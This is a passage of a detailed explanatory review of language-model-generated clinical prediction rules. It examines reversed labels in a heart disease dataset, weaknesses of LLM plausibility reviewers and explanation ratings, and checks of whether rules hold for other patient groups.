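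In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed positive instruction. They asked GPT-5 mini to summarise each patient's record under five headings: a snapshot of the patient, the main risk factors, the protective factors, the unknown facts that could change the risk, and a weighing of the evidence. A second program turned each summary into numbers, and a simple statistical model learned to predict the outcome from them.

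Demirel and colleagues tried this on 15 prediction tasks with records from Stanford Medicine. When the training set had only ten patients with the outcome and ten without it, a statistical model using the summaries reached a mean AUROC of 0.70. The same model reached about 0.60 with the original records, as did a medical model trained on 2.57 million patients. With all the available training patients, the statistical model reached 0.77 using the summaries, and the medical model reached 0.73.

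The headings were probably not the only reason for the improvement. When Demirel and colleagues removed interpretive wording from the summaries, such as statements that a finding raises the risk, performance dropped noticeably with few training patients but hardly at all with many. The pattern was similar on MHL's critical-care data.

The same headings could be useful for rules. If a model had to list the unknown facts that could change a prediction of diabetes from BMI, the obvious entry would be blood glucose, and the rule would then look incomplete. For the CRT rule, an earlier clot would have to go under either risk factors or protective factors, and a model with basic medical knowledge should put it under risk factors. RCA's prediction prompt includes worked examples of weighing evidence on both sides, but its rule-writing prompt specifies only short sentences. But Demirel and colleagues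 tested summaries of individual patients and measured predictions, so it is unknown whether these headings would make rules sounder.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would save the inputs to RCA's rule-writing step at many points in training: the current rule base, the statistical summary and the batch of errors. A model would then rewrite the rules from each set of inputs several times, with prompts that are identical except for one passage:

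- no guidance on medical soundness;
- a general demand for medical support;
- the same demand and the BMI example;
- the same demand, the BMI example and a corrected version of the rule;
- the same demand and a list of headings for risk factors, protective factors and unknowns.

Rana used this paired design for single words. It would separate the effect of the BMI example from the effects of everything else in RCA, because the model would respond to the same patients each time.

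Clinicians would judge each rule without knowing which prompt had produced it. They would need to count close variants of the BMI rule separately from other unsound rules, since a prompt might prevent only the variants. They would also need to count sound one-variable rules, such as predicting diabetes from a diagnostic glucose result. If these disappeared too, the warning would be removing sound rules as well as unsound ones.

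The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of rule bases contain an unsound rule without the BMI example and 15% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 120 independent rule bases for each prompt. If each rule base had ten rules and each rule took two minutes to review, comparing two prompts would take each clinician 80 hours. Many rules would be duplicates, so the actual time could be much shorter, but the workload may be one reason such counts are rare.

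A second stage would run all of RCA with the BMI sentence in the rule-writing prompt, in the checking prompt, in both or in neither. The researchers would count the unsound rules in each final rule base and measure its accuracy on new patients. This would show whether the checking model catches unsound rules that the rule-writing instruction doesn't prevent, and whether sounder rules predict less accurately.

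Testing the newest models as well as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 would be useful. If a recent model writes almost no unsound rules under the first prompt, the warning is unnecessary for that model. If the quoted rule disappears but other unsound rules remain, developers would need another way to find those, because a prompt can quote only mistakes they have already noticed.

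## Whether a model or a clinician can recognise an unsound rule

A clinician, a researcher or another language model has to read the rules to find the unsound ones that a prompt does not prevent. A recent study of heart disease shows that readers can easily miss a fault, even one that affects nearly every rule.

### Heart disease rules that point the wrong way

Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training part of a public dataset of 303 patients and asked for short if-then rules. Each model had one attempt. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to prefer clinically meaningful combinations of variables but to avoid outside medical knowledge. They then turned the answers into Python programs without changing any cut-off or prediction. In each program, the first rule that fits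 a patient determines the prediction.

The study defines 1 as heart disease and 0 as no heart disease. On that reading, the rules contradict basic cardiology:

| Finding | What the rules predict | What a doctor would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Large ST depression during exercise | No disease (GPT-4o above 2, Sonnet above 3.5) | Disease more likely |
| Type 0 chest pain and at least one affected vessel | No disease (GPT-4o) | Disease more likely |
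| The same two findings, by sex | Disease in women, no disease in men (Sonnet) | Disease more likely in men |
| Type 0 chest pain and angina during exercise | No disease (GPT-4o) | Disease more likely |
| Type 0 chest pain and an abnormal heart scan | No disease (GPT-4o) | Disease more likely |
| Another type of chest pain, and age under 56 | Disease (GPT-4o) | Disease less likely than at older ages |
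| Another type of chest pain, an abnormal scan, and a maximum heart rate of 150 or less | No disease (Sonnet) | Disease more likely than at higher rates |

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace that, during exercise, often means the heart muscle is short of blood. Both programs predict no heart disease for a 65-year-old man with type 0 chest pain, two affected vessels, an ST depression of 3 and angina during exercise, but they predict disease for a 40-year-old with another type of chest pain, a normal scan and no ST depression.

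Alaswad and colleagues write that the rules "align with medical intuition", although they add later that they did not formally evaluate clinical validity. The rules use variables that a cardiologist would use but err in their directions, so a reader who checks only the choice of variables will find little wrong.

The study also describes the scan variable, "thal", as thalassaemia status. Thalassaemia is an inherited blood disorder, but the variable's categories (normal, fixed defect and reversible defect) are results of a thallium scan, which shows blood flow to the heart muscle. Nobody can judge whether a rule uses this variable in the right direction without knowing what it measures.

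### Reversed labels in a popular dataset

The models most likely described their data correctly, but the labels in the data were reversed. The original records of the 303 Cleveland Clinic patients come from *Heart Disease Databases* (Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues, 1988). *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) compares several popular copies with the original files and finds that two copies on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, have a reversed outcome, so 1 means no heart disease. One has 303 rows. The other has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients, and people have downloaded it about 386,000 times.

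Alaswad and colleagues do not specify which copy they used, but the codes in the rules strongly suggest that it was one of the reversed copies. Both of those number the types of chest pain from 0, whereas the original file numbers them from 1 to 4. The original also codes the scan results as 3, 6 and 7, so GPT-4o's condition "thal is 2 or less" would never be true there.

The test results point the same way. Alaswad and colleagues report these scores, and the last column follows from them, since only one number of positive patients fits each row:

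| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Test patients labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.2% | 100% | 82.9% | 29 of 61 |
| Naive Bayes | 88.5% | 89.7% | 86.7% | 29 of 61 |
| Four other classifiers | 86.9% | 96.6% | 80.0% | 29 of 61 |
| Sonnet 4.6 rules | 80.3% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 33 of 61 |
| GPT-4o rules | 70.5% | 60.6% | 80.0% | 33 of 61 |

In the original Cleveland file, 139 patients have heart disease and 164 do not. A test set of 61 patients with the same proportions would have 28 with disease and 33 without. The scores for the rules imply 33 patients labelled 1 and 28 labelled 0, which is what reversed labels would produce.

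The classifiers' scores imply 29 and 32, so the classifiers and the rules cannot have been tested on the same patients with the same labels, although the study describes a single test set. The gap of 10 percentage points between the best classifier and the best rules therefore doesn't fairly measure how much accuracy is lost by using the rules.

The third piece of evidence is that all seven comparisons in the table have the wrong direction. A model that misread a small dataset would probably get some of them right. If each direction were an independent coin toss, all seven would be wrong once in 128 times, though the true chance is somewhat higher because the findings are related. A single reversed label explains nearly all of the directions, but there seems to be one exception outside the table, a rule in which Sonnet counts an age above 41 towards disease.

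Reversing the labels leaves the accuracy unchanged but swaps sensitivity and specificity. Alaswad and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's rules tend to over-predict disease and that GPT-4o's miss many cases. If 1 means no disease, Sonnet's rules missed 9 of the 28 ill patients and GPT-4o's missed 5, so a hospital that chose Sonnet's program to avoid missed cases would have chosen the wrong one. A hospital that used either program as published, with 1 meaning disease, would do much worse, because Sonnet's would be right for 12 of these 61 patients and GPT-4o's for 18.

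Chest pain is the hardest direction to check because the original documentation seems to contain an error. It lists type 4, which became type 0 in the reversed copies, as "asymptomatic". According to *Typical Angina, Reversed*, that label is wrong and type 0 is typical angina, the kind of chest pain most suggestive of heart disease. A reviewer who relied on the old documentation would read GPT-4o's rules as "no symptoms, so no disease", which sounds sensible, and would notice neither the wrong label nor the reversed outcome from chest pain alone. The reviewer could still detect the reversed outcome from the ST depression, vessel and exercise conditions, whose meaning is not in doubt.

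It is unclear whether either language model detected the problem. The prompt discouraged them from using the knowledge that would have revealed it. Alaswad and colleagues left the models' explanatory text out of the programs and did not report whether it contained a warning.

### Conditions that change no predictions

GPT-4o's program has another fault, which is visible without any data. Three of its rules predict "no disease" for patients with type 0 chest pain who also have an affected vessel, an abnormal scan or exercise angina. The default rule at the end also predicts "no disease" for patients with type 0 chest pain and none of these findings. The program therefore predicts "no disease" for everyone with type 0 chest pain, which makes it a one-variable rule for nearly half of the Cleveland patients.

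The maximum heart rate has no effect either. GPT-4o's first rule predicts disease if three conditions hold, and its second makes the same prediction from two of the three. The whole program is equivalent to this:

- if the chest pain is type 0, predict 0;
- otherwise, if the scan code is 2 or less, predict 1;
- otherwise, if ST depression is 2 or less and the patient is under 56, predict 1;
- otherwise, predict 0.

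GPT-4o's published program appears to use seven variables, but only four affect its predictions. Alaswad and colleagues list vessel count and exercise angina among the clinically meaningful variables that the two programs mainly rely on, but GPT-4o's predictions never depend on either variable. Sonnet's program also has a redundant condition, that systolic blood pressure is above 106. Removing it changes no predictions, because later rules give patients with lower pressures the same result.

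Extra conditions may make a rule more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) questions the common assumption that people prefer short rules. In about 3,000 crowdsourced judgements, it found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones on some topics. It relates this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. The effect was small, and the participants were not doctors assessing patients. In the dementia study, length made almost no difference to the independent neurologist. Still, a reviewer could easily mistake GPT-4o's eight rules for a careful weighing of the evidence, and would probably object sooner to "if the chest pain is type 0, predict no disease".

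### AgentScore's plausibility reviewer

AgentScore's plausibility reviewer is a language model that accepts or rejects each rule after the statistical tests. It cannot suggest, change or rank rules. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues designed it this way so that it could not introduce anything the data had not already supported.

The prompt instructs the model to consider whether a rule's direction of risk makes sense, its cut-offs are physiologically reasonable, and a doctor could understand it and act on it at the bedside. The model answers "plausible" or "not plausible" with a brief reason. One review costs about half a cent at the prices and text lengths that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report.

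These are good questions, and the heart disease rules needed the one about direction. However, the published prompt has a place for the rule but not for the outcome, and the direction of risk can depend on the outcome. A very low blood pressure raises the risk of death, but it may shorten a stay in intensive care if the patient dies early. Two of AgentScore's tasks predict death in hospital and four predict a long stay, so a reviewer who does not know which task a rule is for has to guess. Adding the outcome to the prompt would be an easy improvement.

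Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues do not report how many rules the reviewer rejected. They measured the effect of removing several other parts of AgentScore, but not the reviewer, so its contribution is unknown. The number of rejections would be useful because a sudden rise would be a warning about the data. If someone ran AgentScore on a dataset with reversed labels, nearly all the rules that passed the statistical tests would predict the opposite of the true outcome, and a competent reviewer would reject most of them.

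The reviewer let unsound rules into the finished checklists. The checklist for death in heart failure gives a point for a white blood cell count between 10 and 20, as well as the point for creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0. Three points mean high risk. A patient with a creatinine of 4, a white cell count of 18 and a blood urea nitrogen of 40, who meets none of the other conditions, gets three points. If the creatinine then rises to 6 and the white cell count to 25, the patient loses two points and is no longer classed as high risk, although both results have become more abnormal.

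Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues defend ranges by arguing that doctors often think in terms of safe ranges, and cite NEWS2, an early warning score for hospital patients. NEWS2 does use ranges, but it generally gives more points to values further from normal. The heart failure checklist instead counts a range of abnormal values as risky, but not the more extreme values beyond it.

The reviewer may have accepted these rules because it could only accept or reject them whole. A creatinine above 1.5 is a reasonable sign of risk in heart failure, and rejecting the rule would have discarded that sign too. A clinician would delete the upper limit and keep the rest of the rule.

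The reviewer is also not very independent. In the main experiments by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, GPT-5 both proposed the rules and reviewed them, although they call the review an independent check. A different model would be a better check, though Zou and Liu found that models from different companies made nearly the same errors about the effects of variables. A table showing the direction of each variable's effect in published studies would also be better.

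### High ratings for wrong predictions

RCA's evaluation allows a comparison of doctors and a model as judges of explanations, though not of rules. Shao and colleagues had each explanation rated from 1 to 10 on four criteria: readability, logic, agreement with medical evidence, and fairness in presenting the factors for and against the prediction. Three doctors scored 100 explanations from each of five methods, including RCA with GPT-4.1 and the language model Qwen3-235B on its own. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored the explanations from the other methods.

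The table compares accuracy with the score for medical evidence:

| Method | CRT accuracy | CRT evidence score | Heart disease accuracy | Heart disease evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA with GPT-4.1 | 87% | 8.87 | 75% | 8.79 |
| RCA with Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8.47 | 56% | 8.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 8.71 | 23% | 8.84 |
| o3-mini | 32% | 6.24 | 22% | 8.84 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 16% | 8.32 | 7% | 8.25 |

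Qwen3-235B was wrong about four in five CRT patients, but its explanations scored nearly as well as RCA's. Baichuan-M2, a model built for medicine, was right about only 14 of the 193 heart disease patients, yet its average explanation score was in the scoring guide's top band, which requires every medical claim to be accurate. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this pattern in their tests with damaged data, where they find no direct correlation between predictive performance and explanation scores. They conclude that modern language models write good explanations whether or not their predictions are correct.

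This does not prove that the judges were careless, because none of the four criteria covers whether the prediction is right. An explanation of why a cancer patient with a catheter might develop a clot can be accurate even if the patient never develops one. The scores are also averages for whole methods. Comparing the ratings of correct and incorrect predictions from the same method would show more directly whether doctors can tell them apart.

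One worked example in RCA's prediction prompt shows why a good explanation is weak evidence. It describes a 35-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who is labelled as having no heart disease. The explanation goes through eight risk factors and then suggests that he may have unmentioned mitigating factors, such as good medical treatment. That suggestion could follow any list of risk factors, and if he had been labelled as having heart disease, the eight risk factors would have been the explanation.

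The model judge is hard to assess because Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed with the doctors' 90% of the time but don't define agreement. Most average scores for medical evidence lie between 8 and 9. If agreement meant a difference of no more than one point, a judge that gave every explanation an 8 might also agree with the doctors most of the time. The 90% figure should be compared with the agreement rate of such a judge, just as accuracy should be compared with the always-no baseline.

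The judge's ratings do carry some information, however. When Shao and colleagues removed the step that checks RCA's rule base, the evidence score for GPT-4.1 on heart disease fell from 8.79 to 6.70, below the 8.64 it had scored without any rule base. Unchecked rules apparently made the explanations worse than having no rules, and the judge detected the difference. Bad rules may be easier to recognise when an explanation has to apply them to a patient.

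Direct comparisons also separated the methods better than scores did. Three clinicians read pairs of explanations, one from RCA and one from Qwen3-235B, and chose the better one. For heart disease, they preferred RCA's use of medical evidence 73% of the time, although the two methods' average scores were almost equal. RCA's predictions were also right more often, which may partly explain the preference. But the result suggests that a reviewer will find it easier to choose between two versions of a rule than to score one version out of ten.

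### Checking a rule for medical soundness

The faults in these examples suggest some checks that a hospital could carry out before using a rule.

Someone who has seen neither the rules nor the results should write down what each variable measures, what its codes mean, and whether a higher value should raise or lower the risk. This should come first because people and models can find a reason for almost any direction after seeing the data. For variables such as body temperature, the entry should also give the value at which the direction changes.

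Comparing this list with the rules takes minutes. One mismatch points to a bad rule, or possibly a discovery. If most of the directions are wrong, the hospital should first suspect the outcome label, then compare the number of patients with each outcome, and the codes of each variable, with the original source of the data. In the heart disease study, this check would have revealed the problem before anyone calculated an accuracy.

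The reviewer should find a source for each direction, ideally a study of the same outcome in similar patients, such as the pooled trials that link earlier clots to CRT. The search also forces the reviewer to establish what the variable is, because nobody could find a study of thalassaemia with "reversible defect" as a result. For a rule with only one condition, such as the BMI rule, the reviewer also needs the sensitivity and false positive rate.

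A short program can test whether each condition affects the predictions by removing one condition at a time and counting how many predictions change. If none change, the condition is redundant. One of AgentScore's kidney checklists gives a point for a haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) between 0 and 30%, and the test would show that the lower limit is redundant. It would also catch a BMI range of 10 to 50, or at least show how few patients that range excludes. Rules can be redundant as a group, as GPT-4o's three rules for type 0 chest pain are, so the program should also try removing several together. Reviewers should then read the shortened version.

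The same program can take an invented patient and raise one value step by step. If the prediction changes from low risk to high and back, someone should explain why. This test would reveal the upper limits on both creatinine and white cells.

**Test the reviewers.** A reviewer who approves every rule may have excellent rules or poor judgement. To find out which, the hospital can mix in rules with known faults:

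| Fault | How to create it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Reverse the prediction of a sound rule | Earlier clot: predict no clot |
| Too little information | Keep only one condition from a sound checklist | Aged 65 or over: predict death from pneumonia |
| Empty condition | Add a range that almost everyone meets | BMI between 10 and 50, and an earlier clot |
| Unjustified limit | Stop counting a risk at its most extreme values | Creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0 |

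The sound rules should come from published sources. If the hospital reversed its own untested rules, some of the originals might already be backwards, as in the heart disease study, so their reversed copies would be correct. A language model has probably read the best-known checklists, so less familiar ones make a fairer test. No reviewer should see both a rule and its reversed copy, because that would give the answer away.

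Reviewers should also judge the rules without knowing how well they performed. In the AgentScore survey, the 18 clinicians rated their trust in a score made by AI at 2.72 out of 5, rising to 4.39 if the score had been externally validated on 50,000 patients. It is reasonable to trust a score more after good validation, but a reviewer who has seen an impressive result may read the rule less critically.

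Suppose a clinician reviews 20 sound rules and 20 faulty ones, and rejects 16 of the faulty rules and 4 of the sound ones. The clinician's sensitivity to faults and specificity are both 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94% for sensitivity. At two minutes a rule, the test takes 80 minutes. A model can review the same 40 rules for about 20 cents, so a hospital can compare the two directly. The model can also review several hundred more rules to narrow its own confidence interval.

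If 10 of 100 new rules are unsound, a reviewer with these scores will reject 8 of those 10, along with 18 of the 90 sound rules, so fewer than a third of the rejected rules will be unsound. Automatic rejection may be acceptable in AgentScore, where the model can easily propose replacements. A hospital with a short list of rules would do better to send the 26 rejected rules to a second reviewer, who would need only 52 minutes to read them.

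## Whether a rule holds for other patients

A rule that passes medical review can still fail at another hospital. RCA's rule-writing prompt requires rules to be "general enough for any patients", but checking this requires data on other patients.

### Who was in the datasets

All 315 patients in Shao and colleagues' CRT dataset had cancer and a catheter, and all came from one hospital. The dataset cannot be used to test how a rule would work for someone with a catheter but no cancer. D-dimer tends to be higher in people with cancer, so a cut-off that works for these patients will probably be too high for patients without cancer.

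The diabetes data cover an even narrower population, as they appear to come from the 1988 study of Pima women described earlier. The ages in RCA's statistical summary fit that study's minimum age of 21, with a 5th percentile of 21 in one group and 22 in the other.

Some of the records are probably copies, which hardly changes the percentages but makes them look more certain than they are. About 60% of the 683 records with a glucose above 124 belong to the diabetes group. If each of these records came from a different patient, the 95% confidence interval would be 57% to 64%. If the summary's 1,661 records describe only 768 women, these 683 come from about 316 women, and the interval is 55% to 66%.

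A rule from this group can look general but make no sense for men. The rule "if the patient has had seven or more pregnancies, predict diabetes" is right for 195 (55%) of the 353 records it applies to, perhaps partly because women with many pregnancies tend to be older, but it can never flag a man. If a hospital entered 0 pregnancies for men, any rule that lowers the predicted risk for patients with no pregnancies would apply to every man.

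The heart disease data may not describe real patients. Shao and colleagues do not name a hospital or country as its source. One of the two patients in RCA's prediction prompt sleeps 5.493276805328829 hours a night, and the other has a blood pressure of 159 but is recorded as not having high blood pressure. No clinic measures sleep to 15 decimal places, so a program probably generated at least some of the values. Two standard statistical methods, CatBoost and lasso regression, also found almost no pattern in the data, with MCCs of 0.02 and −0.01. Noise alone does not explain the results, because the language model Baichuan-M2 was wrong far more often than chance would allow. Still, success on this dataset is poor evidence that a rule would work in a clinic.

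### BMI cut-offs in different ethnic groups

Even a real, well-measured variable can need a different cut-off in another group. Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, followed 1,472,819 adults in England who did not have type 2 diabetes at the start. Over a median of 6.5 years, doctors diagnosed 97,823 of them (6.6%) with the disease.

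Caleyachetty and colleagues estimated how often White people with a BMI of 30 developed diabetes, adjusting for age and sex. They then calculated the BMI at which each of the other ethnic groups had the same rate, and repeated this for a BMI of 25.

| Group | Participants | Mean BMI | Same risk as a White person at 25 | Same risk as a White person at 30 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
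| White | 1,333,816 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| South Asian | 75,956 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 23.9 (23.6–24.0) |
| Black | 49,349 | 27.1 | 23.4 | 28.1 (28.0–28.4) |
| Chinese | 10,934 | 22.6 | 22.2 | 26.9 (26.7–27.2) |
| Arab | 2,764 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 26.6 (26.5–27.0) |

The rule "if BMI is above 25, predict diabetes" would flag a White person with a BMI of 26 but not a South Asian person with a BMI of 24, although the South Asian person has the higher risk. The repaired rule, which recommends a blood test instead of predicting diabetes, has the same problem if it keeps a single cut-off.

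Separate cut-offs would make the rule fairer, but BMI would still not be a good predictor of diabetes. If BMI follows a bell-shaped curve, a cut-off of 19.2 would flag about nine in ten South Asian participants, most of whom did not develop diabetes during the study.

When the study appeared, the World Health Organization and NICE both recommended acting at a BMI of 27.5 for South Asian and Chinese people. NICE also suggested a lower threshold for preventing diabetes in Black people. The 27.5 figure came from measurements of body fat in several Asian populations, with little data on diabetes. It is close to the study's estimates for Black and Chinese people but 3.6 points too high for South Asian people.

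The narrow intervals understate the uncertainty in the exact values. Caleyachetty and colleagues cite a smaller London study that followed 2,533 people for a median of 19 years and put the South Asian equivalent of 30 at 25.2, not 23.9. Medical records also include only diagnosed diabetes. If doctors test South Asian patients more often because they know the risk is higher, they will find a larger share of their cases, and the estimated cut-off will be too low. Both studies still put the cut-off well below 27.5.

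RCA could not have discovered any of this from the diabetes data, which come from a single community.

### Whether a D-dimer below 1.12 is reassuring

RCA's walkthrough ends with a rule that patients, even those having chemotherapy, are less likely to develop CRT if their D-dimer is below 1.12 mg/l and their granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio (GLR) is between 0.86 and 2.63. Shao and colleagues summarise the D-dimer condition as "anything under 1.12 is safe for this group".

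The cut-off is the 75th percentile among patients without CRT. Three-quarters of the patients without a clot therefore have a lower D-dimer, and this would be true whatever the values of the patients with clots. To learn whether a low value is reassuring, one also needs the share of patients with CRT who are below the cut-off. If that share is q, then:

Odds of CRT below 1.12 = overall odds of CRT × (q / 0.75)

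A D-dimer below 1.12 lowers the risk only if q is less than 0.75. The table applies this to the full dataset of 32 patients with CRT and 283 without it, on the assumption that the percentile holds for all 283.

| Patients with CRT who have a D-dimer below 1.12 | Risk of CRT below 1.12 | Risk of CRT at 1.12 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | 4% | 25% |
| 16 of 32 | 7% | 18% |
| 24 of 32 | 10% | 10% |
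| 29 of 32 | 12% | 4% |

The 75th percentile among patients without CRT is 1.12 in every row. Clots raise D-dimer, so the first two rows are more plausible than the last two. But half of the clots in the second row occur in patients with a D-dimer below the cut-off, so "safe" would be a poor description of that row.

RCA's summary gives percentiles for both groups, so the checking model could have compared them.

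Even the right comparison would be imprecise with so few clots. If 10 of the roughly 19 patients with CRT in the training set had a D-dimer below 1.12, q would be 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 76%. That interval includes 75%, the value at which the D-dimer condition is uninformative. The expanded dataset of 1,891 patients would give a much more precise estimate. Its published scores imply that about 11% of them, or roughly 210, had a clot, which would narrow the interval around 53% to about 46% to 60%.

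The GLR condition has a different fault. A high GLR suggests inflammation, so a low one should be at least as reassuring as a normal one. Yet a GLR of 0.5 falls outside the rule's range and doesn't count as reassuring. RCA's explanation of its prediction for another patient described a GLR of 0.5 as well below the risk threshold.

The widened rule also conflicts with RCA's final rule base. For a patient with a D-dimer of 1.05, a GLR of 2, chemotherapy and one other moderate risk factor, the final rule base predicts CRT, but the widened rule makes CRT less likely. Either a later revision removed the widened rule, or the model has to follow one of two contradictory rules.

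### Missing values

Hospitals differ in which tests they order and how they record the ones they skip, so whether a rule works elsewhere can depend on how it treats missing values. RCA's prediction prompt is inconsistent about the zeros that stand for missing measurements in the diabetes data. Both of its worked examples have 0 for insulin and skin fold thickness, but the first explanation presents these as low values that count against diabetes, while the second presents them as possible data anomalies.

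The zeros also distort the statistical summary. Mean insulin is 102 in the diabetes group and 68 in the other group. At least half of the values in the diabetes group are 0, so the mean of the real measurements must be at least 204. In the other group, between a quarter and a half are 0, so the mean of the real measurements is between 91 and 137. A model given the summary will therefore underestimate the difference between the groups.

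AgentScore counts a condition as not met when its input is missing. This is risky mainly for rules used to warn of disease. It is safer for a rule used to reassure, such as the widened CRT rule, because an untested patient gets no reassurance. If missing values were coded as 0 instead, every patient without a D-dimer test would meet the CRT rule's condition that D-dimer be below 1.12.

Shao and colleagues tested RCA with damaged CRT data and describe the loss of performance as minimal. That is fair for the test in which they deleted 10% of the values at random. RCA with GPT-4.1 was then right for 56 of the 63 test patients, compared with 55 on the undamaged data. But when they removed the GLR, it was right for only 41. The scores imply that it flagged 24 patients instead of 6 and found three of the four clots instead of one. A hospital that does not calculate the GLR could therefore get a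 very different balance of missed clots and false alarms. Random deletion is also a mild test, because in practice the missing values depend on which patients doctors were worried enough to test.

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested an alternative on six medical scores, including CURB-65. A language model reads the patient's notes and marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculates every score that is still possible and prompts the clinician for an unknown finding only if the answer could change the risk category.

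A 70-year-old with pneumonia who breathes 32 times a minute, is not confused and has normal blood pressure, but has had no urea test, has a CURB-65 score of 2 or 3, depending on the urea. The risk could be intermediate or high, so the code prompts for the result. If a 40-year-old has none of the other findings and no urea result, the score is 0 or 1. The code does not prompt for the result because both scores mean low risk.

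Vera Zúñiga compared this method with three others on 1,200 artificial emergency cases. The simulated clinician either answered perfectly or was sometimes wrong, vague or unable to answer. Under-triage means placing a patient in a lower risk category than the true one.

| Method | Accuracy, perfect clinician | Under-triage, perfect clinician | Accuracy, unreliable clinician | Under-triage, unreliable clinician |
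|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask about every unknown | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5.5) decides what to ask | 99.6% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| Treat unknown as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |

With the unreliable clinician, treating unknown findings as normal gave the highest accuracy but also by far the most under-triage, wrongly reassuring one patient in twelve. Refusals to answer were counted as errors, and a method that assumes normal values seldom refuses. A hospital that chose by accuracy would therefore pick this method despite its under-triage. Asking only the useful questions took 0.92 questions per case, about half as many as asking about every unknown finding.

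Vera Zúñiga built the sample so that the notes were not enough to determine the category in half of the cases, which could exaggerate the danger. However, the notes were enough in only 52% of 584 published case reports of real patients, so the proportion may be realistic. Treating unknown findings as normal gave the right category for 69% of these reports. The notes in the main experiment were artificial and the clinician was a program, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the exact percentages.

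A rule with one variable has no other finding to fall back on. If that variable is missing, the honest output is "unknown".

### Rules that pass a test on held-out patients

*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules built directly from clinical measurements often fit the training patients but work poorly on others, especially when one outcome is rare, values are missing or many variables are weak predictors. In the paper's alternative, a neural network condenses each patient's record into 16 to 128 numbers, and a small decision tree finds rules in those numbers. The method then identifies the measurements that most influence the numbers and writes a "translated" rule with up to two conditions on those measurements.

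They compared the two kinds of rule on six datasets, five of them medical. These are the mean AUROCs on held-out patients:

| Dataset | Rules built directly from measurements | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Severity of adrenoleukodystrophy (an inherited nerve disease) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes in a US telephone survey | 0.53 | 0.76 |
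| Readmission of patients with diabetes | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The direct rules did badly on three of the five. This does not quite show that they generalise poorly, because Lotfian Delouee and colleagues do not report the rules' scores on the training patients. A rule with an AUROC of 0.53 may have scored almost as low on them. Each direct rule is also only one branch of a decision tree, and the whole tree would probably predict better.

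One translated rule predicts diabetes in the Pima data if glucose is above 127.5 and BMI is above 29.8. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with the roughly 0.73 calculated earlier for the glucose rule, so BMI may be a useful second condition even though it is a poor rule alone. The 1988 program used all eight variables but had a sensitivity and specificity of 76%, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.76. The new test set had only about 154 women, so some of the two-variable rule's advantage is probably luck.

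The test was also not completely separate from the rule-making. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues used measurements from the test patients to decide which variables a translated rule could include. They did not use those patients' diagnoses at that step, so the effect may be small, but a strict test would have used no data from them to make the rules.

The heart disease results are more worrying. One translated rule predicts disease if the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression is 1.4 or less, although both conditions normally suggest a lower risk. The rules that Alaswad and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o and Sonnet were backwards in the same way, and reversed labels would explain the error here too. The rule still had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out patients, because any reversal would affect the training and test patients alike. Only a test on correctly labelled patients from another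 source, or a reader who knows cardiology, could reveal the error.

### Checks before using a rule elsewhere

The *PROBAST+AI* checklist (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a prediction model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions cover the patients and data sources, the variables, the outcome and the analysis. In *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the checklist, two people assessed each study independently and counted any answer of "no" or "probably no" as a concern.

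PROBAST+AI separates risk of bias from applicability. Bias means that the reported performance is systematically too high or too low for the intended patients. Applicability is whether the study's patients, variables and outcome match the intended use. A study of cancer patients could have a low risk of bias and still not apply to a dialysis clinic.

The second checklist covers reporting. In *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2024) list 19 main items, divided into 50 smaller ones, that studies of language models should report. They state that the list is not a tool for judging quality. A study could report every item and still have tested its rule on four patients with the disease. But others can't repeat the test without good reporting. This matters particularly for RCA, because its predictions depend on the prompt and the language model as well as the rules.

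The first check on a single rule is to count, after removing duplicates, how many patients it covers and how many of them have the disease. Suppose a rule predicts "no CRT" and none of the 20 patients it covers had a clot. If their true risk were 10%, the same as everyone else's, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no clots. It would take at least 29 patients without a clot to bring that chance below 5%, and more if the model had tried many rules before finding this one.

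The next comparison, on the same test patients, is with always predicting "no disease" and with the best single-variable rule, which Holte's 1R program can find automatically. Only the patients on whom two rules disagree help show which rule is more accurate. If a long rule base and a glucose cut-off disagree about 20 patients, and the rule base is right about 12 of them, that is weak evidence for the rule base, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time.

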